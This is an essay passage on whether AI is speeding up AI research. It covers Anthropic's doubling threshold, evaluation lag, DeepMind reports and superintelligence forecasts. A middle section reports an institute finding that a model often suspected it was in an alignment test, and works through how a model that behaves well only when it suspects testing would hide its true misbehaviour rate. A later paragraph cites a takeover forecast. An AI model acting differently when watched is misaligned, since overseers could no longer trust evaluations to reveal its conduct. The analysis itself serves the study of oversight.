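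That threshold is progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much to the research. It counts as met if Anthropic observes or expects that pace and can plausibly attribute the doubling to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had published a safety document saying that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

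The estimate was 1.9, with plausible values from 1.3 to 3, so no measurement could have shown on which day Anthropic crossed a line at 2. A rule based on expectations is therefore better than one that requires proof, but it leaves the decision to a company that stands to lose money if it expects the line to be crossed.

Evaluation is already late. METR's staff were at Anthropic for about eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. If the pace of progress had doubled, the company's models advanced in that time by about 22 weeks' worth of progress at the original pace. METR's conclusions were only a week old when it published them, but if the pace doubled again, the models would advance by 44 weeks' worth during an evaluation of the same length.

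### A different report from Google

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and investment.

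A few weeks later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. He made the comment in an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International.

He may have been thinking of newer work, or he may have been promoting his company. But both statements could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a laboratory needs more and more research effort to keep up its pace, and AI could be supplying the extra effort. AI would then be a major cause of progress without making progress any faster. So a steady index doesn't prove that AI contributes little, and the large share of code that AI writes at both companies doesn't prove that research has sped up.

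DeepMind's report is still the best reason not to generalise from Anthropic to other companies. The two companies use different indexes and may organise their research differently, so one could have doubled its pace while the other had not. An outside evaluator with the same access to both could determine whether their pace differs.

### Testing a system that suspects a test

Faster evaluation would not be enough if AI systems behaved differently while people were evaluating them. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In 96% of cases in its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend.

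Suppose a model would misbehave one time in ten if it thought nobody was testing it, and never if it suspected a test. If it suspected 960 out of 1,000 tests, it would misbehave in only about four of the other 40, so evaluators would put the rate at 0.4% instead of 10%. Running ten times as many tests would reduce the margin of error, but the estimate would still be about 0.4%.

The Institute's result does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently when it suspects a test. If the model also suspects a test 96% of the time in ordinary use, its behaviour in tests may be quite a good guide to its behaviour there. But evaluators can no longer assume that a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. Making tests more realistic, or looking inside the model for its reasons, is extra work that adds to the part of each cycle that is hard to speed up.

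Anthropic's June essay, as reported by Tom's Hardware, warns that although AI systems now seldom act against their makers' intentions, they could do so more often, and in ways that are harder to explain, as they build their successors. On this account, people could lose their understanding of AI systems even while each new system passes its tests.

### How soon?

METR's report led several forecasters to expect faster progress. Cotra thinks superintelligence would arrive within a year if the trend continued, with each improvement speeding up the next, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes talks and an interview in which Paul Christiano says that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and that he wants developers to pause until they have better alignment and security.

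The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence on 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. Earlier in the year, he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason is how quickly AI has progressed in mathematics.

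Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

These forecasts are closer than their dates suggest, because they concern different events. A person could expect AI to outperform the best experts by 2030 and still think automating all work would take another ten years. The forecasts do differ about the next three years, and much of the reason for Patel's change of mind is open to question. Machines learn fastest where checking answers takes little time and computing power, and answers in AI research are harder to check than those in mathematics. A program that trains a small model faster gets a score within minutes, but finding out whether an idea still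 works in the largest models may take weeks and a great deal of computing power. Progress in mathematics is therefore better evidence about the thinking that goes into AI research than about the experiments.

Even Erdil's forecast leaves people who evaluate AI little time to spare. A one-in-five chance of an explosion before 2029 is too high to ignore, and a new evaluation institute could easily spend two of the years before then hiring staff and negotiating access to laboratories. If Erdil's median is right, governments would have about fourteen years to train evaluators and agree on review rules that bind every laboratory. On Patel's timetable, they would have about four, and most of the reviewers would be people who are already working.
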